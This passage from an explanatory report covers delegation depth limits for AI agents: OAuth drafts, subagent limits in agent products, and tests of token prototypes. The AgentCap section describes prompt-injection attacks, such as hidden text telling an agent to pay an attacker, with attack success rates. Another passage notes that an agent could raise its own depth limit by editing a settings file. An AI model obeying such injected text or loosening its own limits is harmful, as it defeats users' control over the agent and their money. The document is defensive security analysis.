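1. The actor signs a statement, called a step proof, that contains the workflow's identifier, the hash of the chain so far, the actors it is allowed to know about and the next recipient.
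2. The server checks the signature and checks that the token the actor wants to exchange was meant for that actor.
3. The server combines the previous hash with a hash of the new proof and signs the result.

Apart from some fixed fields, the calculation is *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, H(*proof*ₙ)), where H is the hash function. Replacing an early proof would change every hash after it. The hashes alone don't show who signed what, so an investigator also needs the proofs, and somebody has to keep them.

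These rules would block the splice in Alice's chain. In a verified profile, the booking agent could not add the invoice agent with just a copied token, because the booking agent lacks the invoice agent's signing key. Even if the invoice agent signed willingly, the server should refuse, because Alice's token was meant for the booking agent.

The draft would also treat Binula's case differently. An actor can renew its token for the same recipient without adding an entry to the chain, but it can't use a renewal to switch recipients. Since Binula's actor tried to exchange a token meant for another recipient, the server would normally refuse. The actor would have to exchange the token it originally received again, and the chain would then list the actor only once.

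Unlike Jones and colleagues, Prasad and colleagues require every authorization server to enforce a maximum chain depth. Each operator chooses the maximum, with ten entries as the recommended default, and the server must reject any exchange that would exceed it. Recipients may set stricter limits on the part of the chain they can see. They say the limit is meant to keep long chains from exhausting a server's resources and to keep the record understandable, so its purpose is not mainly to contain authority. The draft does not limit how many new tokens a server may issue from the same point in a chain (fan-out).

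### Why a hidden chain cannot be counted

The three levels of disclosure exist because some organisations don't want to reveal the whole chain to every service. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a bank that sends a wire payment through six services, including checks for sanctions and fraud. Each service needs only the identity of the service that called it, and revealing the rest of the chain would expose the bank's internal controls for no benefit. But in an emergency repair to critical infrastructure, the chain disclosed to the last system should include the engineer who requested the change, the incident commander who approved it and the security officer who signed it off.

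Suppose Alice's bank accepts at most two actors, and her chain has three.

| Disclosure | Actors the bank sees | Bank's count | Result with a limit of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Planning, booking and payment agents | 3 | Rejected |
| Subset, with one agent hidden | Planning and payment agents | 2 | Accepted |
| Subset, with no `act` claim | None | Unknown | Nothing to count |
| Actor only | Payment agent | 1 | Accepted |

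The same chain can pass or fail the bank's depth limit depending on what the server hides. With actor-only disclosure, the bank always counts one actor, so its limit has no effect. The bank can't work out the depth from the hash either, because the hash is the same size however many steps went into it. Prasad and colleagues also forbid recipients from inferring a chain's length from what the token leaves out.

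The authorization server still has a record of every actor it has added, so it can enforce its own limit. The bank has to trust that the server counts correctly and that its maximum is set sensibly. When a chain crosses into another company, that company's server, like the bank, may receive only the last actor's identity. It could then limit the whole chain only if the first server shared its records.

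A server could in principle reveal the number of hops without the names. The bank could then apply its limit, though in the wire payment example an outsider could learn something about the bank's controls from the number alone. The draft seems to rule out revealing the number this way, because no other field may reveal more about the chain than the chosen profile allows. Other 2026 drafts put a maximum depth in the token.

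### The OAuth Actor Profile and the state of the drafts

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) is a more modest proposal to make `act` claims look the same in different kinds of token. The draft adds a field for the type of actor, so a service can distinguish an AI agent from a person. Under the draft, services should base access on the subject and the outermost actor together, much as in RFC 8693, and each deployment decides which actors may act for whom.

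McGuinness's main example is also a trip, which Alice authorizes an AI agent to book. The request passes from her employer's systems to a travel company and then to an internal service there, and servers turn her login token into three others in succession. The actor changes only when a new party starts presenting the token, so the four tokens involve two actors, the agent and the travel company's booking tool. Counting tokens instead of actors would therefore give the wrong depth.

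The profile doesn't let a service verify earlier hops independently, so McGuinness wrote two optional companions to it. In McGuinness (2026), *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs*, each actor signs its own hop. McGuinness (2026), *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, adds signed records of which server added each actor. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that `act` captures only the actors' identities, and they propose also recording the constraints that applied at each hop.

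All five documents are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire within six months unless the author posts a new version. None has a name starting with "draft-ietf", the prefix for drafts that a working group has adopted.

| Draft | Version and date | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | 01, 15 June 2026 | Current until 17 December |
| Delegation chain (Liu and colleagues) | 00, 6 June 2026 | Current until 8 December |
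| Actor profile (McGuinness) | 00, 30 April 2026 | Expired on 1 November |
| Hop proofs (McGuinness) | 00, 4 July 2026 | Current until 5 January 2027 |
| Actor receipts (McGuinness) | 00, 4 July 2026 | Current until 5 January 2027 |

The two companion documents have thus remained current longer than the April version of the profile they extend. RFC 8693 is the only finished standard among these documents, so a developer who builds a chain of agents on it today has to set a depth limit in the authorization server's own policy or go without one.

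## How would the hop limits proposed for AI agents work?

Engineers proposed several hop limits for AI agents in 2026, but only in individual Internet-Drafts that no working group has adopted and that are not standards. These drafts also compete with many others; *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) mentions several dozen individual drafts on some part of agent identity or delegation.

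Three drafts put a maximum depth in the token. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a number that falls at each hop. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) and *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) number the tokens upwards from the root and set a maximum. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Liu and colleagues, Sweeney, and Hassan, 2026) instead leaves the maximum to whoever runs the servers.

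| Draft | Version and date | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 03, 24 July 2026 | 25 January 2027 |
| Asor | 01, September 2026 | 7 March 2027 |
| Niyikiza | 01, 15 June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | 00, 6 June 2026 | 8 December 2026 |
| Sweeney | 00, July 2026 | 29 January 2027 |
| Hassan | 01, September 2026 | 6 March 2027 |

All six were current on 5 December 2026, though the draft by Liu and colleagues had three days left.

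### Why put the number in the token?

Li and colleagues, Asor, and Niyikiza all want agents to be able to extend a chain without contacting the authorization server. Niyikiza's reasons are that agents call tools in quick succession, work across company boundaries and sometimes lose their connection. If agents don't contact the server, the chain itself has to include the limit, as with proxy certificates.

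Asor describes offline tokens and Sweeney's server-based protocol as two halves of one design. The fields in an offline token give the verifier information that a central server would already have, so they are redundant if a server takes part in every hop.

### Counting down

On Alice's trip, the scheme by Li and colleagues would work as follows:

1. The authorization server issues a root token to the planning agent. The token contains a fingerprint of the planning agent's public key.
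2. The planning agent writes a child token containing the fingerprint of the booking agent's key, and signs it with its own private key.
3. The booking agent does the same for the payment agent.
4. The payment agent sends the bank all three tokens in order. It adds a proof, signed with its own private key, that covers this one request and this exact chain.
5. The bank checks the root with the authorization server's key. It checks each child with the key whose fingerprint appears in the token before it.

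A thief who copies the chain can't use it without the payment agent's private key, so these are not bearer tokens.

Each root token must contain a `max_delegation_depth` field, a whole number from 0 to 65,535 that sets how many levels of tokens may follow. If a token has the value *m*, its child may have any value from 0 to *m* − 1. If the child has no such field, its value is *m* − 1. A token with the value 0 can have no children, but its holder can still use it to access a service.

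| Token for | Signed by | Value | Bank's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | Authorization server | 2 | Starting value |
| Booking agent | Planning agent | 1 | Allowed, because the maximum is 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Payment agent | Booking agent | 0 | Allowed, because the maximum is 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Currency agent | Payment agent | Any | Rejected, because the payment agent's value is 0 |

Alice's trip has three hops but needs a value of only 2, because her grant to the planning agent creates the root token. The payment agent has a value of 0, so it can pay the airline but could not bring in a currency agent to convert the price.

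This is the integer rule that the SPKI designers drafted in 1997 and then dropped, so the bank would reject the whole chain if a number in it were too high. The default is safer than in X.509, because a root token without the field is invalid, whereas leaving out the limit in X.509 allows a chain of any length.

The upper end of the range is unusable in practice. A child token like the draft's example is about 520 bytes once encoded, and the agent sends the whole chain in an HTTP header. Many web servers and proxies limit headers to about 8 KB by default, enough for about 15 such tokens. A chain of 65,535 tokens would take up 34 megabytes.

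Li and colleagues' proposal has no equivalent of X.509's exemption for self-issued certificates. If the booking agent moves to a new machine and signs a child token for its own new key, that token uses up a level. To avoid this, the agent has to get a new token from the planning agent.

If a child token omits the field, the number of further hops it permits can also depend on which parent token it follows. A child token doesn't identify its parent, so it is valid after any token that contains the same key's fingerprint and grants enough authority. Suppose the booking agent uses one key for both Alice and Bob, and its token from Alice has a value of 1 while its token from Bob has a value of 4. A child token without the field permits no further hops in Alice's chain but three in Bob's. Li and colleagues recommend a separate key for each token, which prevents this. Writing the number explicitly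 in the child token would also prevent it.

### Asking Alice for an exact depth

The planning agent can ask for a particular depth when it requests authorization. The authorization server must grant exactly that depth or refuse the request. If the agent asks for 2 and the server allows at most 1, the agent gets no token. The rule probably exists because a smaller depth could leave a flight reserved with no agent able to pay for it.

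Besides the usual permissions, Alice has to agree that the planning agent may bring in other agents without asking her or the server again, and she has to agree to the maximum depth. If she refuses a depth of 2, the server can't treat that as consent to a depth of 1, or even 0. If the agent doesn't request a maximum depth, the server chooses one, and Alice still has to agree to it.

The draft leaves the design of the consent screen to the server. Li and colleagues recommend that the screen show the permissions, services, lifetime and depth, and not suggest that the server will approve each later hop.

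Alice may not learn much from the number. She can't tell from a depth of 2 which agents will take part, or whether there will be two or two hundred. Li and colleagues seem aware of this, since they forbid agents from presenting a token as evidence that the user approved a particular delegate. The planning agent also has to predict the depth before it starts, which the SPKI designers thought nobody could do reliably.

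Liu and colleagues let the authorization server pause a delegation and ask the user about it. The user sees the new agent's identity, its permissions and whether the delegation crosses into another organisation. Liu and colleagues recommend asking when an agent is new to the user, an operation is risky, or the chain enters another organisation without an existing agreement. Their examples of risky operations include financial transactions, so Alice would probably see the payment agent's name before it could spend anything. For a payment of 310 euros, that seems more useful than agreeing to a limit of 2 hops in advance. But Alice has to be available, and the offline drafts are meant for agents that keep working when she isn't.

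In Niyikiza's proposal, an agent's request lists the tools and arguments it wants but not a maximum depth, which the server sets. Asor doesn't describe how an agent requests a root token or what the user sees.

### Counting up

Asor uses three fields. `del_depth` is a token's position in the chain, starting from 0 at the root. `del_max_depth`, which the root must contain, is the maximum chain length. Every token except the root also has `par_hash`, a hash of the parent token's signed content.

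The relevant part of the payment agent's token could look like this:

```json
{
  "del_depth": 2,
  "del_max_depth": 3,
  "par_hash": "(hash of the booking agent's token)",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agent_delegation",
    "scopes": ["airline.pay"],
    "constraints": [{"key": "euros", "max": 310}]
  }]
}
```

The bank first checks every signature and compares each `par_hash` with the token before it. The depth check is step 3 of the procedure. The root must have position 0, each later token must have a position one higher than its parent's, and the last position, *n*, must satisfy

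*n* < `del_max_depth` of the root.

On Alice's trip, the planning agent has position 0, the booking agent 1 and the payment agent 2. If the root's maximum is 3, the bank accepts the payment agent because 2 < 3. It rejects a currency agent at position 3. The bank then checks that no token has more authority or a later expiry date than its parent, that the payment agent has the right private key, that nobody has revoked any of the tokens and that the payment is within the limits.

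The spending limit is easier to express here than in the scheme by Li and colleagues. Asor defines a "max" constraint, so the bank can check that 310 is less than 400. Li and colleagues allow structured permissions, such as a sum of money, only if a specification defines how to tell whether one permission is narrower than another. Otherwise, the bank must reject any delegated token that contains a structured permission.

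The parent hash prevents the reuse that Li and colleagues' tokens allow. A child token made for Alice's chain can't be used in Bob's, even if the booking agent uses the same key in both, because the hash matches only one parent.

As written, though, Asor's procedure requires a valid signature on each token but doesn't say that the parent's holder must have made it. Li and colleagues and Niyikiza both require this. Without the rule, somebody with only a copy of the booking agent's token could compute its hash, write a child token and sign it with an unrelated key. A careful programmer would probably add the missing check, but some implementations might omit it.

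### What would a limit of 5 permit?

Asor, Sweeney, and Liu and colleagues all suggest a hop limit of 5. The same number works as a path length in an X.509 or proxy certificate, but these systems count different things.

| System | Field | Allowed below a credential with the value 5 | Value that allows no further delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.509 | Path length | Six certificates: five intermediate CAs and one end certificate | 0 |
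| Proxy certificates | Proxy path length | Five proxies | 0 |
| Li and colleagues | `max_delegation_depth` | Five tokens | 0 |
| Niyikiza, at the root | `del_max_depth` | Five tokens | 0 |
| Asor, at the root | `del_max_depth` | Four tokens | 1 |

X.509 permits one more than the others because the final certificate doesn't count. Asor permits one fewer because the root does.

The last two rows could cause trouble because Asor and Niyikiza use the same field name, `del_max_depth`, with different rules. Niyikiza allows a token if its position is less than or equal to the maximum, while Asor requires it to be less. If Alice's root token has a maximum of 2, Niyikiza's rule accepts the payment agent at position 2 and Asor's rejects it. Asor intends the two drafts to converge, which will require choosing one rule. Programmers could easily confuse the two comparisons, as the history of path lengths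 in OpenSSL suggests.

Further along the chain, the number also means something different depending on whether the scheme counts down or up. In Li and colleagues' scheme, which counts down, a 5 always means five more levels. In Niyikiza's, which counts up, a 5 in the payment agent's token leaves only three levels, because that token is already at position 2. The two methods otherwise carry much the same information, since a holder can subtract its position from the ceiling to find how many levels remain. Counting up has the small advantage that a single token shows how far it is from the root.

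Liu and colleagues recommend a default limit of 5 hops, but their draft is inconsistent about whether the user's grant to the first agent gets its own record. In their main example, agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, and the chain has two records. In their discussion of attacks that hide part of a chain, the same delegations produce three records because the user's grant to A is also recorded. Two programmers could therefore both follow the draft and disagree about whether a chain is too long.

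### Can an agent in the middle lower the limit?

Suppose the root token allows a fairly long chain, but the planning agent wants the booking agent to pay the airline without involving another agent. The planning agent writes a lower limit into the booking agent's token, but the booking agent ignores it and creates a token for the payment agent.

| Draft | Limit in the root token | Limit in the booking agent's token | Bank's decision on the payment agent |
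|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 5 | 0 | Rejected, because a token with 0 can't have a child |
| Niyikiza | 5 | 1 | Rejected, because position 2 is above 1 |
| Asor | 5 | 2 | Accepted, because the bank compares position 2 with the root's 5 |

Asor's current version forbids a child token from raising the limit, and the bank checks this in step 4. But the length check in step 3 uses only the root's value, so the bank ignores any reduction in a child token. The rule against raising the limit has no effect on the chain's length either, since the bank wouldn't use a child token's higher number.

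The fault lies in this comparison, not in counting upwards, since Niyikiza's draft also counts upwards and avoids the fault. That draft requires every token to contain the maximum, forbids a child from raising it, and compares the child's position with both its own maximum and its parent's. Asor could get the same result by requiring the field in every token, rather than only in the root as the current version does, and comparing *n* with the last token's value instead of the root's.

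It matters because the planning agent knows more about the task than the authorization server did when it issued the root token. The server might reasonably allow five tokens for travel in general, but only the planning agent knows that this booking needs no further help. Li and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on the smallest sufficient depth. In both of their use cases, an agent at the end of the chain can receive a depth of 0, so for those agents the number works as a yes/no flag.

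### How the other drafts handle depth

| Draft | Field in the token | Suggested value | Who sets the limit | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | None, but the chain has one record per hop | 5 | Operators of the authorization server and of each service | Authorization server at each hop, then the service |
| Sweeney | None | 5 | Whoever implements the protocol | Delegation Server, which handles every hop |
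| Hassan | None | Left to each verifier | Verifier | Verifier |
| Niyikiza | `del_depth` and `del_max_depth` | 3 in the example token | Root issuer, and later holders can lower it | Verifier |

In the draft by Liu and colleagues, the authorization server must refuse a hop that would exceed its maximum, with an error message citing the depth limit. A service should reject a chain longer than it allows, even if all the signatures are valid. The draft is less firm about requiring a maximum at all, since one passage calls the check optional and another says that implementations should enforce it.

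In Sweeney's design, agents never hold the user's real credentials. A Delegation Server stores them and makes each call at the agent's request. To delegate further, the agent has to request a new token from the server, which checks that the new token grants less than the old one. The server can therefore enforce a depth limit without a field for it in the token.

Hassan's main example is a car rental. A person authorizes a general assistant, which delegates to another company's booking agent, which contacts the rental service. Before evaluating any links in the chain, the service counts them and rejects the chain if there are more than its own maximum. The person can't set a depth limit, but the September version lets a chain carry a different kind of limit, a "write budget" that applies to the whole chain. The verifier keeps the running count.

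A rejected agent may not find out that its chain was too long. The August version of Hassan's draft requires the same response to every failure, so that an attacker can't learn which check failed. An honest booking agent whose chain is one link too long would get the same response as a forger. Li and colleagues suggest that operators publish their limits so that agents can avoid chains that won't work, which would help here too.

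The drafts by Li and colleagues and by Niyikiza also let verifiers set their own ceiling, but it applies to the limit written in the token as well as to the actual chain. If the bank's ceiling is 3 and the limit in Alice's root token is 5, the bank must reject the token even when the planning agent calls the bank directly, with no further delegation. A server that sets a generous limit to be safe could therefore issue tokens that stricter services reject.

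### Reasons for having a limit

Most of the drafts' reasons for hop limits concern computing resources. A verifier has to check a signature and compare permissions at every link, so Li and colleagues want to stop attackers from tying it up with long chains. They recommend rejecting an oversized chain before doing any computationally heavy work. Hassan and Niyikiza give similar reasons.

This justifies some limit, but not one as low as 5. An ordinary server can easily check far more than five signatures per request. Niyikiza treats the limit that protects the verifier as a separate setting, which might have to be much higher for large swarms of agents than for simple chains. A verifier can also limit the size of what it reads. Niyikiza recommends at most 64 KiB for a token and 256 KiB for a chain, so four tokens of the maximum size would fill a chain whatever its depth limit.

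Token size is a better reason for a limit near 5. Liu and colleagues estimate that each hop adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five hops add 2.5 to 5 KB. This leaves some room for the rest of the token within the common header limit of 8 KB. At 1,000 bytes per hop, eight hops alone would fill the header. Liu and colleagues also describe how to avoid this problem by storing the chain on the authorization server and putting only a link to it in the token. The token then stays the same size at any depth, but fetching the chain requires an extra request.

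Sweeney gives a different reason, that unlimited delegation leads to "exponential revocation cascades and audit complexity". When a user cancels a delegation, Sweeney's server has five seconds to cancel everything that descends from it. But exponential growth comes from fan-out, which a depth limit doesn't control, so a limit of 5 doesn't guarantee that the server can finish in time. Asor acknowledges that the token format can't limit fan-out and leaves that limit to the system that issues the tokens.

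Only a few of the reasons concern authority itself. Niyikiza wants the issuer to be able to limit how many times agents extend trust offline under one grant. Hassan wants to limit how far authority can travel between organisations. Liu and colleagues add that a very long chain may indicate a faulty or malicious setup, which is a reason to investigate it but not necessarily to reject it.

None of these arguments shows that a sixth agent in a chain is more dangerous than a fifth. Prasad and colleagues chose a limit of 10. Liu and colleagues come closest to deriving their limit, but it depends on the size of HTTP headers.

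Niyikiza also warns against setting the limit too low. Issuers should leave room for agents that start subprocesses, hand work to another operator or move to a new key, which are the extra levels that worried the SPKI designers. Agents later in the chain can't raise the limit. If the booking agent has no levels left, it can't give the payment agent a token for one payment of 310 euros, and it may share its own token for 400 euros instead.

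## What limits do working agent systems impose, and what have tests shown?

Several agent products already limit how many levels deep agents can start other agents. Their makers set these limits to control cost and runaway work. A nested agent usually keeps most of the authority of the agent above it. Limits on how many times authority can be passed on appear mainly in research prototypes. Tests of those prototypes show that software can reject a chain that is too long, but they don't show that rejecting it prevents harm.

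### Runaway work and authority

The hop limit in an Internet packet is a counter that stops runaway work. Each router decides only where to send a packet next, so after a link fails, two routers may briefly send packets back to each other. Without a limit, a packet could circulate between them indefinitely and use up capacity. The sending computer sets the limit, often to 64, and each router subtracts one before passing the packet on. If the count reaches zero, the router discards the packet and normally sends an error message back to the sender.

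A packet's hop limit has nothing to do with permission. A firewall normally treats a packet with 60 hops left the same as one with 5. The starting value hardly matters, because ordinary routes take far fewer than 64 hops and a packet caught in a loop soon uses up any starting value. An authority limit, such as the path length in a certificate, has to be much more exact because it separates delegates the grantor would accept from those it wouldn't. Whether the limit is 1 or 2 can decide whether Alice's payment goes through.

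Routers normally forward a single copy of a packet, so a packet limited to 64 hops causes at most 64 steps of work. An agent can start many others, and if each starts ten, three levels of delegation produce 1,110 agents. That is probably why most agent products also cap the number of agents that run at once.

### Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. It can start subagents, which work on part of a task with their own instructions and return a summary. Anthropic recommends them for jobs that produce a lot of output, such as running tests, because the output then stays out of the main conversation.

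Claude Code's rules on nesting subagents changed repeatedly in 2026. Subagents could not start other subagents until version 2.1.172, which Anthropic (2026) released in the week of 8 June with a cap of five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". The official documentation still ruled out nesting after the release, according to claudefa.st, an independent site about Claude Code.

The limit of five at first applied only to background subagents, according to release notes reposted by the site Matins (2026). Foreground subagents, which make the main conversation wait for them, could start nested chains of any length until a fix the same month.

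In July, Anthropic turned nesting off by default. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reports that the same version limited concurrent subagents to 20, so a single message could no longer start an unlimited number of background agents. By late November, the default allowed three layers of subagents below the main conversation. Anthropic could change the depth limit this freely because nobody's permissions depended on it. A certification authority that changed its path lengths from five to one to three within six months would break its customers' certificates.

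Users can change the depth limit in a setting, and a value of 1 turns nesting off. When a subagent reaches the limit, Claude Code removes its tool for starting agents, so the subagent does the work itself. A fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far, keeps the tool at the limit but gets an error if it tries to start an agent.

Suppose Alice's planning agent is the main conversation. The booking agent is then in the first layer and the payment agent in the second, so the trip fits within the default limit of three layers. With a limit of one, the booking agent could not start the payment agent and would have to pay the airline itself, if it had the tools. The limit might therefore move the payment to an agent with broader permissions. Under the token schemes in the Internet-Drafts, by contrast, the bank would reject a payment agent that was too deep in the chain.

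The limit of 20 subagents running at once applies across the session. If Claude tries to start another, it gets an error with an instruction not to retry, but it can start one once fewer than 20 are running. A session has no limit on the total number of subagents, so all 1,110 agents of the three-level tree could run in turn. Anthropic exempts sessions in ultracode mode from the limit. The number running can also exceed 20 when finished subagents resume, because the system doesn't check them against the limit.

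A cap on the number of agents running at once may limit depth indirectly. A subagent normally waits for reports from the subagents it has started. If a waiting subagent counts as running, a single chain of 20 would use every slot, even if the depth setting allowed a longer chain.

The depth setting can sit in an ordinary settings file on the user's computer. An agent that edited the file could in principle raise its own limit, much as a Kerberos service could once change the forwardable flag in its own tickets. Claude Code's file tools ask the user before editing settings files, and at the end of October Anthropic (2026) extended this safeguard to the local copy of an organisation's centrally managed settings.

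### Codex, OpenClaw and LangGraph

Codex is OpenAI's equivalent product. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* gave its default maximum depth as 1, with the main session at 0, so the main agent could start subagents but they could not start their own. Codex also allowed at most six open agent threads at once. In batch jobs that used one subagent per spreadsheet row, it stopped each subagent after 1,800 seconds by default.

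OpenAI advised users to keep the depth at 1 unless they needed more. At greater depths, a broad instruction to delegate could produce "repeated fan-out", with higher token use, longer waits and more load on the user's computer. (Tokens here are the pieces of text that a model processes and that providers charge for.) OpenAI warned that the cap on open threads did not remove the cost and unpredictability of deeper nesting.

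By September, OpenAI's list of Codex settings no longer included a maximum depth. It still included a cap on concurrent threads, which Codex set automatically by default. Codex may still limit nesting depth, since a program can have a fixed limit that users cannot adjust.

In July, OpenAI told developers who build their own agents on its models that multi-agent runs have "no fixed limit on tree depth". By default, three subagents could be active at once across the whole tree, including children and grandchildren but not the main agent. Developers could set that number as high as they liked. OpenAI's *Agents*, a reference for a related programming interface, lists only two multi-agent settings, which control whether subagents are allowed and how many may run at once. Offering a concurrency cap but no depth limit is hard to reconcile with the June warning that a concurrency cap does not address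 the risks of depth.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, limits each agent to five active children by default. The stated purpose is to prevent "runaway fan-out" from a single agent. A nested agent's children do not count against the main session's limit, so the total can multiply with each level. Three levels would allow 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 active agents, and five levels would allow 3,905, though a separate setting can reduce how many run at once.

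OpenClaw also has a maximum depth, at which an agent loses the tools for starting other agents. According to OpenClaw, a change to the maximum also applies to existing sessions, so a running agent can gain or lose those tools. The limit in a signed token, by contrast, stays the same until somebody issues a new token.

LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of connected steps, has a recursion limit that counts rounds of execution rather than levels of delegation. If two agents keep handing a task back and forth, the count rises until LangGraph stops the run with an error. The recursion limit is the closest equivalent to the packet counter because it ends a loop even if the loop adds no new agents.

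| System and date | Nesting | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, June 2026 | Five levels | No session-wide limit on subagents until July |
| Claude Code, July 2026 | Off by default | 20 |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Three layers by default | 20 |
| Codex, June 2026 | Off by default | 6 |
| Codex, September 2026 | No depth setting listed | Adjustable |
| OpenAI's programming interface, July 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 by default |
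| OpenClaw, September 2026 | Adjustable maximum | 5 active children per agent |

All of these settings control runaway work. Even products that stop an agent from starting others do so to limit the size of the agent tree.

### What a nested agent may do

A Claude Code subagent inherits the main conversation's permission rules and, unless the subagent's definition says otherwise, most of the main conversation's tools. A subagent in the third layer can't start another agent, but it can edit files and run commands if the rules allow it. Codex subagents inherit the main session's sandbox, which restricts what their commands can reach on the computer and the network.

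Attempts to give a subagent less authority do not always succeed. A user can define a subagent with a stricter permission mode, but Claude Code ignores this if the main conversation is in one of three modes that approve actions without asking each time. Codex similarly reapplies the approval and sandbox choices the user has made during the session when it starts a subagent, even if the subagent's own file sets different defaults. In Claude Code, leaving a tool off the subagent's list is safer, because the subagent then does not receive the tool in any permission mode.

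Claude Code also has an allow-list for delegation, but it covers only the first hop. For example, a user can start a session with an agent that may launch only "worker" and "researcher" subagents. If a subagent's definition contains the same list, Claude Code ignores the names and lets the subagent start other types too, as long as it has not reached the depth limit.

Anthropic is much stricter about approvals. No message from any agent counts as the user's answer to a permission request, and no agent's message can change another's permission settings. The rule works like an SPKI delegation flag set to FALSE for the power to approve, and it applies equally at every depth. Since June, messages from the user's other sessions have not carried the user's authority either. A subagent's report reaches the main conversation under a header stating that any approval inside it is only the subagent's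 own words.

However, if a background subagent asks for permission to do something and the user grants it for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies that permission to the whole session, including the main conversation. Alice might think she was allowing only the payment agent to contact her bank, but every agent in the session could now do so. A lower depth limit would not prevent this, because the permission spreads upwards as well as down.

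Sessions can also message one another outside the tree of subagents. In Anthropic's desktop app, a programming session can send a limited number of messages to the user's other sessions before it must wait for the user to type again. Anthropic raised that limit from 10 to 20 on 9 November 2026. The message count tracks activity since a person last took part, which nesting depth cannot show.

### AIP and its depth test

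*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes a working prototype that adds a maximum delegation depth to the Biscuit token format. The person or system that starts a chain signs a root block that sets the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum depth, which is 3 by default. Each agent that delegates then appends a block that names the recipient, narrows the permissions and states a purpose.

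The maximum of 3 counts these added blocks. On Alice's trip, the root block would cover the planning agent, and the booking and payment agents would need one block each. The payment agent could then delegate to one more agent, which could not delegate further. Prakash doesn't explain why the maximum is 3, and elsewhere calls a depth of 5 the recommended maximum.

In one of Prakash's examples, a coordinating agent may use any tool and spend up to $5. It gives a research agent search and browsing tools and a 50-cent limit, and the research agent gives a temporary helper only the search tool and a 10-cent limit. As with SPKI's spending limits, each limit applies to a single token, so another program has to track the total.

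Prakash tested six kinds of attack, with 100 attempts at each:

- an agent uses a tool that nobody delegated to it;
- an agent delegates a second time when the maximum depth is 1;
- an agent presents an expired token;
- the verifier checks a token against the wrong key;
- an agent delegates without stating a purpose;
- an attacker alters a character in a token.

AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary signed JSON Web Token stopped four of the six kinds of attempt, but did not stop those with an extra delegation or a missing purpose. Without authentication, all 600 attempts succeeded.

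The depth test measured only whether AIP rejected chains that were too long. The second delegation wasn't designed to be harmful, and the same rule would have rejected an honest one. Repeating the attempt 100 times adds little, since the check is a fixed comparison that should give the same result each time. The ordinary token has no depth rule to enforce, so comparing it with AIP shows that AIP has an extra feature but not whether that feature makes anyone safer.

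The test of a missing purpose has a similar weakness. AIP requires only that the purpose field is not empty, so an agent could pass by entering one meaningless word. Prakash acknowledges that the design does not stop agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold, either alone or together.

### AgentCap and harm prevented

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) tests a broader system against attacks that try to cause damage in a simulated setting. AgentCap stands between an agent and its tools. For each proposed action, a policy engine decides whether to issue a short-lived token, and a gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In the sample policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The policy also requires that the agent has looked up the balance and that the recipient comes from a trusted source, such as the user's request.

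AgentCap uses an allow-list of delegation rules. Each rule specifies which type of agent may delegate to which, and sets a maximum depth. The sample rule lets a supervisor delegate to a worker with a maximum depth of 3. An organisation could thus allow long chains for research and short ones for payments, which a single system-wide limit would not permit.

When an agent delegates a token, the new token must cover the same action on the same resource. If *b* is the number of calls allowed, *e* the expiry time and *d* the remaining depth, the new values must satisfy

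*b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

The number of calls and the expiry time may stay the same, but the depth must fall at every hop, as in the integer rule that the SPKI group drafted and dropped. The gateway follows the chain from the last agent back to the original token. At each hop, it checks the signature, the limits, and whether anyone has revoked the token.

Suresh and Gao ran their tests with two older OpenAI models, on 949 tasks from the AgentDojo task set and 1,054 from InjecAgent. Each task included a prompt injection, which is a hostile instruction hidden in material that an agent reads. For example, a bank transaction might contain text telling the agent to send money to the attacker.

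| Tasks and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

These figures measure harm prevented, at least in simulation, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted. With the protection in place, the agents completed fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, three fewer with GPT-4o and seven fewer with GPT-5.4. Suresh and Gao ran each test once, so the figures don't show how much the results would vary.

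The depth limit can hardly have contributed to this result, because both sets of tasks involve a single agent using tools, with no delegation chain to limit. The remaining attacks on GPT-4o also had nothing to do with depth. Some aimed only to make the agent write a particular answer, which a check on tools can't prevent. In others, the policy didn't mark a sensitive argument or an untrusted source.

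In separate tests that did involve delegation, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. This supports the rules on attenuation and on tying tokens to a session, but Suresh and Gao report no result for the depth limit alone. To find out whether the depth limit prevents harm, researchers would have to run the same attacks on chains of several agents, changing only the limit and keeping permissions the same.

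### What a longer chain costs

Prakash measured how token size and verification time grow with the number of delegations. The times below are averages from 100 runs on a laptop, for Python and Rust versions of the software.

| Delegations | Token size, Python | Checking time, Python | Token size, Rust | Checking time, Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 bytes | 0.110 ms | 520 bytes | 0.188 ms |
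| 1 | 832 bytes | 0.178 ms | 940 bytes | 0.292 ms |
| 2 | 1,172 bytes | 0.248 ms | 1,316 bytes | 0.403 ms |
| 3 | 1,512 bytes | 0.315 ms | 1,696 bytes | 0.516 ms |
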